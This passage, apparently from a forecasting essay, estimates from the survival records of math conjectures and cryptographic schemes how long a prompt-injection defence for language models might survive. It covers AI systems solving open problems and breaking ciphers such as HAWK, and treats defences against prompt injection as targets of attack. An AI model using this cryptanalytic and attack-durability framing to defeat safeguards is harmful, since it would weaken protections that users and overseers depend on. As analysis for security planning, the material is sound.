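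The number of mathematicians has grown too. If having more mathematicians leads to faster solutions, an average over past centuries understates today's rate. However, there is little evidence of a speed-up before AI. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, looked at 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in how long the proofs took, although the number of publications had grown exponentially. One explanation is that new conjectures appeared about as fast as new mathematicians, so each conjecture got roughly the same attention. But with only 61 conjectures, all of them solved, the study could easily have missed a modest change.

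### Why the shape of the curve is unknown

Hisano and Sornette also tested whether the hazard is constant. They simulated histories in which the supply of conjectures grew by 2% a year and each conjecture had a random waiting time. They did this with four families of distribution (exponential, lognormal, inverse Gaussian and Burr type III), tuning each to match the real waits and the real ratio of solved to open conjectures. All four fitted about equally well.

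To show why, the table compares the constant 1% rate with a lognormal distribution that has the same median, 69 years, and a standard deviation of 1.2 on the log scale. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, and the hazard first rises and later falls. The last column gives how many of 144 conjectures would be at least that old if the supply had always grown by 2% a year.

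| Years since posed | Still open, constant rate | Still open, lognormal | Conjectures this old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 85% | 97 |
| 50 | 61% | 61% | 53 |
| 100 | 37% | 38% | 19 |
| 200 | 14% | 19% | 3 |
| 400 | 2% | 7% | 0.05 |

The constant-rate and lognormal curves separate only after a century or more, when almost no conjectures are left to compare them with. For young problems, the choice between them makes little difference. A constant rate gives a problem of any age a 4.9% chance of being solved in the next five years. The lognormal gives 3.6% for a problem that has been open for 4 years and 5.4% for one open for 13.

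A constant rate can't fully explain the data, though, because half a dozen solved conjectures on the list took much longer than the model predicts. One is the honeycomb conjecture, which was written down by 36 BCE and proved by Thomas Hales in 1999 (Lipton and Regan, 2019, *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*). At 1% a year, the chance of a conjecture staying open that long is less than one in 500 million. Either some conjectures are far harder than others, or the chance of a proof was far lower in antiquity than it is now, and probably both.

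Hisano and Sornette wrote that they "cannot really reject" the constant rate, which is a much weaker claim than having evidence for it. They also wrote that the process changes too much over time, and the data are too few, to draw a meaningful conclusion. The 1% is their reluctant best guess, and people who use it for other fields should include these caveats.

### A test of Laplace's rule

Fixing a list of open problems in advance and waiting to see which are solved avoids the biases of memory. The forecaster Nuño Sempere did this with 206 conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems as it stood on 1 November 2022. *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (2022) is the archived dataset, and *Measure is unceasing* (Sempere, January 2023) describes the test. The list is still a selection of well-known problems. Sempere skipped conjectures without a full Wikipedia page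 or a substantial section in one, along with many conjectures about primes, and approximated some dates.

Sempere used Laplace's rule with yearly trials to assign each conjecture a probability, then simulated how many of the 206 would be solved. The table compares the resulting 90% ranges with the numbers expected from the two constant rates.

| Period | Laplace's rule, 90% range | Expected at 1% a year | Expected with a 117-year half-life |
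|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 to 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 years | 11 to 24 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 years | 23 to 40 | 20 | 12 |

Laplace's rule predicts more solutions than the constant 1% rate does because many of the conjectures are fairly young. The middles of its ranges are about what it would predict if every conjecture were some 50 years old, when it gives a 1.9% chance of a solution each year. That chance falls to 1% only when a conjecture is 98 years old. Lipton and Regan noticed a similar conflict between the constant rate and Gott's rule, which gives the higher chance of long survival once a conjecture is more than 87 years old. They concluded that at least one of the two must be wrong, and observed that only the constant rate is supported by data. But those data are sparse beyond 87 years, so they do little to settle the question for old conjectures.

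Sempere promised to become more sceptical of using Laplace's rule in arbitrary fields if the count fell outside the 99% range. The published wide ranges are 98% ranges: 4 to 18, 9 to 27 and 20 to 43. The next step would be to see whether the rule could be fixed, for example by adding imaginary years of failure until it matched the three-year count, then testing it on the five-year and ten-year counts.

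The three-year check was due in January 2026, but Sempere's page had no results as of August 2026. Somebody could still do the grading, and the three-year count would be the most useful for judging the rule, because later counts will include the many conjectures that AI systems have settled since January. The ranges also appear to treat the conjectures as independent. If one new method can solve dozens at once, the range should be much wider than 23 to 40.

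### What happened to P versus NP

Nobody had settled P versus NP by 2024, though the magazine had given a 50% chance that someone would, and Hisano and Sornette 41%. The Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, is 0.25 for the magazine and 0.17 for Hisano and Sornette. The problem was still publicly open on 28 November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) wrote in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that it had confounded scientists for 55 years.

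That is little to judge a method by, since an event with a 41% chance is more likely not to happen. Hisano and Sornette don't show how they calculated the 41%, and they say that it allows for growth in the number of mathematicians. But a constant rate of 1% a year over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely, to 2024 also gives 1 − exp(−0.53), or 41%. If they got it this way, 41% is the chance that a conjecture posed in 1971 would be solved by 2024, which wrongly ignores that this one had already stayed open for 41 of those years by 2012. For the remaining 12 years, the same rate gives 1 − exp(−0.12), or 11%. Letting the rate grow by 2% a year from 2012 raises this only to 13%. The magazine's 50% may contain the same mistake, since it too came from a distribution of total waiting times.

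The corrected forecast looks better in hindsight, with a Brier score of 0.01, but the outcome favours it over the 50% forecast by a factor of only 0.89/0.5, or 1.8. Many other models would have done as well. Applied in 2012, Gott's rule gives a 23% chance of a solution, and the 117-year half-life gives 7%. None of these forecasts uses any information about P versus NP except its age, and the two constant-rate forecasts don't even use its age.

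Experts have also had trouble predicting the timing. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P and NP differ, which researchers had regarded as a warm-up for the original conjecture since the late 1970s. The next day, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) put 96% on P and NP being different, but when he asked whether the proof would come tomorrow or in a year, his answer was "Who the hell knows?" A day later, as Basu and Sabin report, he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". A base rate of 1% a year cannot reflect that change, because it comes from a period in which people did nearly all the proving.

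## How research effort and AI change the rate of solution

A forecast in calendar time assumes that every year of research is equally productive. The 2027 and 2032 forecasts in *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* do this, as does any constant rate per year. The assumption is harmless while each problem gets roughly the same attention from decade to decade. It failed badly for mathematics in 2026, when AI systems, and people using them, resolved about a third of the most-discussed open problems in half a year. A forecaster can allow for such a change by measuring research effort instead of years. It is still hard to judge how much of the new rate will last, because some of the resolved problems may have been easier than they looked.

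### Counting effort instead of years

Suppose that each unit of research effort has the same chance of solving an open problem, whenever it takes place. Then

S = exp(−r × total effort)

where r is the hazard per unit of effort. With the same effort every year, this is the constant-hazard model again. Otherwise the hazard in any year is r times that year's effort.

Suppose one unit is the research a problem gets in its first year, and the rate of solution, r, is 0.59% per unit, which gives a half-life of 117 years at constant effort. Effort grows by 2% a year for 50 years, reaching 2.7 units a year. By then the problem has received 86 units and has a 60% chance of still being open. Then AI multiplies effort by ten. The next five years bring 143 units, more than the previous 50 years, and the chance of a solution in those five years is 1 − exp(−0.0059 × 143), or 57%.

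| Assumption about the next five years | Units of effort | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Same yearly average as in the first 50 years | 8.6 | 5% |
| Effort keeps growing by 2% a year | 14 | 8% |
| Effort jumps tenfold, then grows by 2% a year | 143 | 57% |

Someone who fitted a constant rate to the first 50 years would have forecast 5%. That forecast would be only a little too low with slow growth alone, but it is far too low with the jump.

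The formula probably overstates how much extra effort helps, because ten groups pursuing the same idea get little further than one. If duplication meant ten times the effort raised the hazard only √10 times, the 57% would fall to 23%. AI effort also partly replaces human effort. For example, the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon has solved dozens of the problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he has stopped trying now that AI solves them.

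But r can also rise if AI systems try approaches that people don't. One of the 2026 results came from applying algebraic number theory to a question about points in a plane, which nobody had done successfully before.

The larger difficulty is that nobody has a good measure of effort. Hours of a mathematician's time don't convert into hours of computing, and the amount of computing varies enormously from problem to problem. The average result in OpenAI's October 2026 release took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of those three hours at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had earlier spent millions of dollars of computing on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated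 math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). In practice, forecasters infer the change in effort from the change in results, so the formula can describe a jump after it happens but doesn't predict one.

### From school contests to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point, but Olympiad problems have known answers, and success with open questions came slowly at first. On Christmas morning 2025, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto posted what he believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had published the answer in 1977. By 4 January 2026, Barreto and his friend Liam Price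 had a genuine solution to a different problem. *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that AI had helped to solve around 50 Erdős problems by late March.

More important results followed. On 20 May, OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge lists conjectures aged 30 and 153 years among those disproved in July. On 1 August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on questions whose main result had not improved for at least a decade. On 6 October, it released 722 papers on 372 problems.

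On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spaced. Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a preliminary algebraic version of P versus NP, followed three days later.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to early December. In no earlier year had the number exceeded four. If the hazard h was constant over the half-year, exp(−0.5h) = 0.68, so h is about 0.77 a year. A 117-year half-life corresponds to 0.006, which makes the new rate about 130 times as high. On the effort scale, those six months did the work of 65 years at the old rate.

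The factor of 130 is rough because it compares two different lists and depends on the period chosen. The difference in lists matters less, because djbinder counted fewer than 32 resolutions in all the years from 1992 to 2025, or less than 1% a year. People counted the resolutions in these six months because there was a wave of them, and spreading the same 32 over a full year would halve the hazard to 0.39. The 32 resolutions are also not independent, since one new model can solve many problems within weeks. The count is much weaker evidence about 2027 than about 2026. Taken literally, a hazard of 0.77 means a half-life of 11 months, and only 2% of today's open problems would still be open after five years.

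The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki extrapolated in this way in August 2026, when he expected AI to have solved "say 99% of the current questions" by the end of the year. In December, 68 of the 100 most-discussed problems were still open, so his forecast looks certain to fail, even though the most productive months in the history of the subject came shortly after he made it.

### The attempts that failed

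Calculating a success rate requires counting failures as well as successes. Willison noticed in August that OpenAI had not revealed how many problems it had tried before announcing ten results. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour that the number was about 500, which would imply a success rate of 2%. In October, OpenAI gave a denominator of about 4,000 problems.

Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's account, 63% of the 372 problems in that release are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, too few to change the rate much. It is less clear what population of problems the 6% applies to. Henry Wilton, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), complained that OpenAI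 had not explained how it selected the problems.

Lists that other people compiled avoid this difficulty. The largest is the database of Erdős problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom started in 2023. In August 2026 it had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. Another is FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of research questions from Epoch AI, whose *About FrontierMath* gives the lack of a denominator as one reason for creating the set. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in August that AI had solved three of the set's 50 problems.

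| Problems | Date | Number | Fully solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Erdős problems tried by Google DeepMind | January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Open Erdős problems in formal logic, tried by Google DeepMind | May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | To early August 2026 | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| Problems tried by OpenAI | October 2026 | About 4,000 | About 234 | 6% |
| 100 most-discussed problems | Six months to December 2026 | 100 | 32 | 32% |

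The shares rise down the table, but the problems, models and spending differ from row to row. The last row covers every attempt by anyone in the world over six months, while the DeepMind and OpenAI rows each cover one company's attempts.

A better test of acceleration tracks one list of problems over time. The evaluation organisation METR looked for such lists in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). The number theorist Ben Green keeps a list of 100 open problems, and mathematicians resolved 13 of them from 2019 to 2025, or about 2% of the open ones each year. In roughly the first seven months of 2026, two more were resolved, along with half of another, a yearly rate of about 5%. In August, METR correctly judged that this kind of evidence for acceleration was weak, but the October release followed less than two months later.

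### Neglected problems and famous ones

Many of the early successes involved problems that few people had worked on. In its January run, DeepMind found four new solutions to Erdős problems and nine old ones that people had forgotten. Neglected problems can also appear to be solved quickly without any AI. In the 20 months to August 2025, Bloom changed the status of 111 problems in his database from open to solved. The database held fewer than 1,000 problems at the time, so the rate was at least 7% a year, more than ten times the rate for Wikipedia's conjectures. Some of the 111 were old solutions that had only recently been found, and the website drew new people to the problems.

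The effort formula shows why neglect matters. Suppose each serious attempt has a 5% chance of solving a certain kind of problem. About 86% of such problems would still be open after three attempts, but only about 2% after 75. A problem that has resisted 75 attempts is therefore probably much harder than this kind, while one that has resisted three may not be hard at all. This range is realistic, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports estimates that 2–4 mathematicians have seriously attempted some problems and 50–100 have attempted others. Understanding AI added that the three problems solved by August were mostly among the less interesting ones.

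Neglect doesn't explain the autumn results, however. The group theorist Xiaolei Wu wrote that the October release contained almost all the major open problems in his field. Leech and colleagues count 90 results on the 500 problems that language models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. So even if OpenAI tried all 500, it made progress on 18% of them, compared with about 8% of the rest. This doesn't show that important problems are easier, because OpenAI may have used more computing on them, and a special case of a famous problem is more worth publishing. But the pattern would be surprising if the model could solve only neglected problems.

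Counterexamples make up only 21% of the October release. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that they account for a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures are evidence against another suggestion, that AI mostly finds counterexamples because they can come from a search and are often quick to check. The May and July results had encouraged this view.

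It is difficult to say whether the hardest problems remain unsolved, because people will tend to call whatever remains the hardest. P versus NP was still open in late November, and Wu noted with some relief that the Whitehead conjecture in topology was still open after the October release. The edition of ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) from the day of that release still included Goldbach's conjecture and the Collatz conjecture. But the Riemann hypothesis was reputed to be at least as hard as any of these.

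In July, Epoch AI proposed a more useful dividing line, which is whether a problem needs new theory. Even the most impressive AI results had by then only applied known techniques, and perhaps the remaining problems need more than that. Epoch AI concedes that people can only tell which problems needed new theory after seeing the solutions. In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a result the mathematician Tim Santens had thought "complete science fiction". According to Leech and colleagues, the paper presenting the proof describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

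Past failures by AI are also a poor guide. Around the time of the August release, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had also tried the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, without success, according to Understanding AI. OpenAI solved one of them, Navier–Stokes, within about two months. In its August survey, METR also tracked the best proven limit on how fast a computer can multiply large grids of numbers, and saw no sign of acceleration. In November, OpenAI announced that it had settled that question, which had been open since the late 1960s (Herbst 2026, *167 Years, Then a Week*).

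### Why the rate should fall after the first wave

Any method first solves the problems that suit it best. If OpenAI's 4,000 problems had all been equally hard, and one round of computing solved 6%, ten rounds would solve 1 − 0.94^10, or 46%. The real share would almost certainly be lower, because the first round has already solved the easiest ones.

The same sorting can lower a measured rate very quickly. If 42 of the 100 most-discussed problems were within reach of the AI systems of 2026, with a half-life of three months, and the other 58 were still resolved at the old rate of 1% a year, the total would match the 32 resolutions in the first half-year. The table follows both groups for two years and compares them with a constant hazard of 0.77.

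| Half-year | Resolved, two groups | Still open, two groups | Hazard per year, two groups | Still open, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 68 | 0.77 | 68 |
| 2 | 8 | 60 | 0.26 | 46 |
| 3 | 2 | 58 | 0.08 | 31 |
| 4 | 1 | 57 | 0.03 | 21 |

Both models fit everything known so far, but under one, nearly three times as many problems remain open after two years as under the other. The example makes the extreme assumption that no better AI arrives. To keep the rate at 32% in the second half-year, new AI systems would have to put about 18 more problems within reach. That is not far-fetched after a year in which the best systems went from obscure Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis. A single half-year of data can't show whether depletion will lower the rate more than better AI raises it.

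Easier problems can run out without AI too. The Open Problems Project lists 78 questions in computational geometry. Its contributors and readers know of 17 that have been resolved, 13 by 2010 and four from 2011 to 2024. METR warns that missing dates make it impossible to calculate an exact rate, but the slowdown is what one would expect if researchers solved the easier questions first.

New problems could hide the decline by refilling the lists. ProofAtlas, for example, moves resolved problems out of its top 500, so the number on the list stays the same however many people solve. The replacements may also be worse. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues that good open problems are being used up faster than they can be replaced. It is easy to pose new problems whose answers would teach us nothing, such as finding an extremely remote digit of pi. In a passage that Willison quotes, Tao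 adds that a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. This gives mathematicians a reason to keep their best questions private, which would keep those questions off the lists.

A fair measurement therefore has to follow problems that were already on a list, such as the 68 left on djbinder's. If the hazard stays at 0.77, about 22 of them will be solved by early June 2027, compared with about eight if the two-group example is right.

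## How long cryptographic schemes survive

A cipher is only an apparent solution to the problem of keeping a secret, and it lasts until someone breaks it, whereas a solved conjecture stays solved. The hazard rate for ciphers is therefore the chance per year of a break, not of a solution. A forecast for prompt injection needs the records of both conjectures and ciphers, because a defence that seemed to work would start out in the same position as a new cipher. Researchers broke almost half the submissions to a recent US competition within six years, and they have broken some schemes that had survived for more than a decade.

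### Weakened, broken and withdrawn

People call a scheme "broken" at different moments. A theoretical weakness is an attack that takes less work than the designers promised, though it may still need far more computing power than anyone has. A practical break is an attack that somebody carries out. Withdrawal happens when users stop using the scheme, which may take decades.

MD5 and SHA-1 went through these stages slowly. Both are hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Digital signatures rely on these fingerprints, so nobody should be able to create a collision, which is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint.

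| Stage | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 1992 | 1995 |
| Theoretical weakness | 1996 | 2005 |
| Practical break | 2004 | 2017 |
| Withdrawal | Still in some products in 2024 | US government deadline at the end of 2030 |

Hans Dobbertin, who found the 1996 weakness in MD5, advised against using it for signatures, but many people kept using it. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced real collisions. In 2008 a team used about 200 game consoles to forge a certificate with which they could have impersonated any secure website, and in 2012 the spying program Flame was found to carry a forged Microsoft signature. In July 2024 researchers could still exploit MD5 in RADIUS, a system that controls logins to many company networks.

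A 2005 attack on SHA-1 cut the work of finding a collision from 2^80 steps to 2^69, about 2,000 times fewer but still too many to carry out in practice. Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the first collision in 2017, using about 6,500 years of CPU time and 110 years of GPU time. SHA-1 was published in 1995, so its lifetime is 10 years if a forecaster counts to the 2005 attack, 22 years if they count to the first collision, and 35 years if they count to 2030, NIST's deadline for phasing it out.

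Researchers broke MD5 in practice 8 years after finding a weakness in it, and SHA-1 after 12 years. These gaps are poor estimates of the usual warning time, because both examples are famous for having been broken. In 2011 researchers found an attack on AES, the world's most widely used cipher, that was about four times faster than trying every key. Fifteen years later, that attack has had no practical consequence.

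### The post-quantum competition

A better sample would follow every scheme in a group from the start, whether or not anyone broke it. A competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, comes close. NIST wanted to replace the public-key systems that a large quantum computer could break. In December 2017 it accepted 69 submissions and invited anyone to attack them.

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who had helped design several of the submissions, counted the failures. A submission counts as broken if known attacks put the security of its smallest version below the competition's minimum, roughly the work needed to break AES with a 128-bit key.

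| Group | Submissions | Broken by 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Those still unbroken when the first round ended in January 2019 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Those NIST chose for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

Experts wrote these submissions knowing that other experts would attack them, and nearly half failed anyway. The schemes that NIST chose did worse than the larger group of unbroken ones, probably because researchers had more reason to attack a scheme that might become a standard and so were less likely to find flaws in the rest, not because NIST chose badly. Bernstein cautions that the true failure rates could be much higher than the known ones.

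The count includes both small shortfalls and complete collapses, and two of the collapses came very late. Rainbow, a signature scheme first published in 2005, was one of NIST's three signature finalists when Ward Beullens showed in February 2022 that a laptop could recover a key for its smallest version in a weekend. SIKE, which used a design from 2011, advanced to NIST's fourth round on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Larger keys could have fixed Rainbow but would have made it unattractive, and no fix was found for SIKE.

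### What survival is worth

The competition allows a rough test of whether the hazard falls with age. Researchers broke 21 of the 69 submissions in the first 13 months, a hazard of −ln(48/69)/1.1, or 33% a year. They broke 12 of the remaining 48 over roughly the next four and a half years, a hazard of 6% a year.

This large drop doesn't show that any scheme grew safer, because the weak ones are broken first. Experts also spent less time attacking the submissions that NIST rejected, so the hazard per hour of attack may have fallen much less than the hazard per year. A submission's chance of known failure was 48% at the start and 25% once it had survived the first round, a year of open attack by experts.

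More years of survival don't reliably bring further halvings of the hazard. At a single conference in August 2004, researchers announced collisions for MD5, SHA-0, HAVAL-128 and RIPEMD, four hash functions that dated from 1992 or 1993. The designs had a lot in common, and advances against one helped against others, so their survival records were closer to one observation than to four. Someone measuring hazards in 2003 would have seen each design pass a decade without a collision, and might have mistakenly counted that as 40 years of good evidence.

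Rainbow was 17 years old when it was broken, and SIKE's design was 11. Late breaks like these are consistent with a hazard rate that depends on the date as well as the scheme's age. The rate would stay low while attackers have only old ideas and jump when someone has a new one.

### HAWK and the arrival of AI attackers

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found a much better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme entered in a later NIST competition. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The one researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

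The attack reduced the number of steps needed to recover a key for HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. But the designers would have had to double the size of the keys to restore the promised security, and small keys were much of HAWK's appeal. They withdrew it the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

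At a break rate of 6% a year, one candidate broken in its third year wouldn't be surprising, but it is surprising how little work the break took. If 60 hours of a model's work can find what two years of review missed, then years of review are a poor measure of how much attack a scheme has withstood. The effort formula for conjectures applies here too, with attackers' effort in place of mathematicians'.

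Many ciphers repeat the same scrambling step in rounds. Researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to judge how close a cipher is to being broken, without relying on its age. Anthropic reports that the model Mythos made the best attack of its type on a 7-round version of AES 200 to 800 times faster, though the full cipher has 10 rounds and remains out of reach. Against LEA, a cipher for small devices, the model found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

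The AES work also exposed a weakness in survival records, which is that a strong reputation discourages attacks and the lack of attacks then strengthens the reputation. Claude's first runs ended almost at once, with the conclusion that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher in existence. A researcher had to prompt Claude several times before it searched for anything new. Human cryptographers presumably make similar judgements about what to spend their careers on.

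### Forecasts of when a key would fall

RSA, the public-key system that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. That August, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* offered $100 for reading a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129. Gardner reported Rivest's estimate that factoring even a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers factored RSA-129 in April 1994, after eight months of work on some 1,600 machines.

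The error in the estimate of 40 quadrillion years came mainly from misjudging existing algorithms rather than failing to foresee new ones. The inventors' 1978 technical paper gave a formula for the fastest method then known. For 129 digits it comes to about 7 × 10^17 operations, which a machine doing a million operations a second would finish in 23,000 years. The volunteers used the equivalent of about 5,000 years at a million instructions a second, so the formula was fairly close. Faster computers can't explain an error this large, because getting from 40 quadrillion years to eight months takes about 56 doublings of speed, or 84 years if speed doubles every 18 months, and only 17 years had passed.

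Better algorithms followed. In 1996 a team factored RSA-130, which is one digit longer than RSA-129. *Factorization of RSA-130* (1996) reports that a newer method needed only a fraction of the computer time used for RSA-129.

In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul treated attackers' computing power and better algorithms as separate sources of error. Their standard was the security that DES, an older US cipher, had offered in 1982. They assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months, attackers' budgets would double every ten years, and better algorithms would halve the work of factoring every 18 months. Under these assumptions, an RSA key needed 952 bits to meet that standard in 2000, 1,369 in 2010 and 1,881 in 2020.

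The largest RSA modulus that anyone had publicly factored by 2020 had 829 bits. This isn't directly comparable with the key size Lenstra and Verheul recommended for that year, because they wanted to keep out a rich attacker, while researchers set records with whatever machines they can borrow. But their assumption that better algorithms would halve the work of factoring every 18 months was too pessimistic, at least for public research. At that rate, factoring would have become over 100,000 times easier from 2000 to 2026, and published methods have improved far less.

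Forecasts are much more accurate when an attack already exists and only its price has to fall. In 2012 Bruce Schneier published an estimate by the Intel engineer Jesse Walker that a SHA-1 collision would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. The computing for the 2017 collision would have cost as little as $110,000 at Amazon's cheapest rates.

The factoring records of 2026 belong with computing power. Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September, as Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, records, breaking a record that had stood since February 2020. On 19 September Stephen Weis factored a number of 896 bits with Claude's help, which Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, announced along with the two primes. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics chips, and the job took ten days and about 30 chip-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA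 Encryption?*

The two records set within 16 days were slightly behind the long-run trend, though they looked like an acceleration. Records grew from 426 bits in 1994 to 829 in 2020, or about 15.5 bits a year, and a straight line through those points reaches 896 bits in 2024. It reaches 2,048 bits, a standard size for RSA keys, at the end of the century. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the question, estimates that a 2,048-bit key is 35 billion times harder to factor than Weis's number. Closing that gap would take 35 doublings of computing power, or more than 50 years if computing power doubled every 18 months.

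### Retirement dates for a break nobody can date

Both extrapolations assume that nobody finds a better algorithm, and by December 2026 that assumption was in doubt. On 2 December, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A day later, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cited experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that both had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

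Neither the companies nor the government has named the schemes, and NIST's statement of 3 December doesn't either, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a warning from Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and received a briefing. He told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other common public-key system, is affected. If his advice reflects what the companies found, the affected schemes are 49 and about 41 years old, far older than Rainbow. Outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses are theoretical or close to practical. The companies say the weaknesses "have always existed", so the schemes' decades of survival reflected only how hard people had looked and with what tools.

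NIST already planned to deprecate RSA and elliptic curves in 2030, meaning that users could continue at their own risk, and to disallow them after 2035. Nobody knows when a quantum computer will be able to break these schemes, and NIST didn't base the dates on a prediction of when one would. But eavesdroppers can store encrypted messages today and read them after a break. The cryptographer Michele Mosca therefore adds the time a secret must keep to the time needed to replace the system. If those are ten years and five years, the replacement has to begin at least 15 years before the break. A deadline can therefore make sense even if a break before it is unlikely.

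A plan like this also has to change when the odds change. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own systems several years from now, but have moved that to the first half of 2027. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the new warning came a month before an existing 1 January deadline for US systems that hold classified information.

The replacements also have a theoretical weakness. In November Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the standards that came out of NIST's competition. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers judged that the attack needs vastly more computation against these standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical. The panel expects the attack to improve and can't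 say whether it will ever matter in practice. It still recommends continuing the move to the replacements, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and building systems so that operators can quickly replace a failed scheme.

### A newly announced AI defence

Suppose a research group announces a defence against prompt injection that nobody can yet break. If it resembles a new submission to NIST's competition, it has about a 30% chance of being broken in its first 13 months and a 48% chance of being broken within six years. If it survives a year of serious attack, the chance that it is broken in the following four and a half years is about 25%. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance that some defence will have survived such a year by 2030 should therefore give only about a 15% chance that one will do so and then stay unbroken for another four and a half years.

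These figures are probably too optimistic when applied to AI defences. A cipher's designers state exactly how much work an attack should take, and they can draw on decades of theory about which designs fail. They can also often counter an improved attack by using a longer key. Researchers who build defences for language models have no agreed class of attacks to rule out and no equivalent of a longer key.

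How long a defence has survived also means little unless we know what attacks it survived. For Carlini's question about open-weight models, "has been out for a while" would have been a reasonable test when all the attackers were people. After HAWK, a better test would set an attack budget, such as $100,000 of work by the best available AI system, and would be repeated whenever a stronger system comes out. Surviving defences built on the same idea should count as roughly one, since a single new attack could defeat them all, as happened to the hash functions in 2004.

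Companies may keep using a defence even after it has been publicly broken. MD5 was still used to protect network logins 20 years after its first collision was found, so predicting when companies will stop relying on a defence requires a separate forecast from predicting when it will fail.

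## How long software security flaws took to fix

Companies can be as slow to adopt a working fix as they are to drop a broken cipher. Programmers had sound fixes for memory corruption and SQL injection, two of the most damaging kinds of software flaw, before anyone published a description of the attacks, yet both flaws are still common. A forecast of when AI systems will be secure therefore has to include both the time it takes to find a fix and the time developers then take to adopt it. Nobody has found a general fix for another old problem, stopping an untrusted program from leaking data.

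### Memory corruption

A program written in C might set aside 16 bytes of memory for a visitor's name. If the visitor sends 200 bytes and the program doesn't check the length, the extra bytes overwrite whatever is stored next to the name. That often includes the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the current function ends. In *Buffer Overflows*, Cowan, Wagle and colleagues explain that the attacker needs suitable code in memory and a way to make the program jump to it. One long "name" can supply both, because it can contain the attacker's code and a new return address that points to it.

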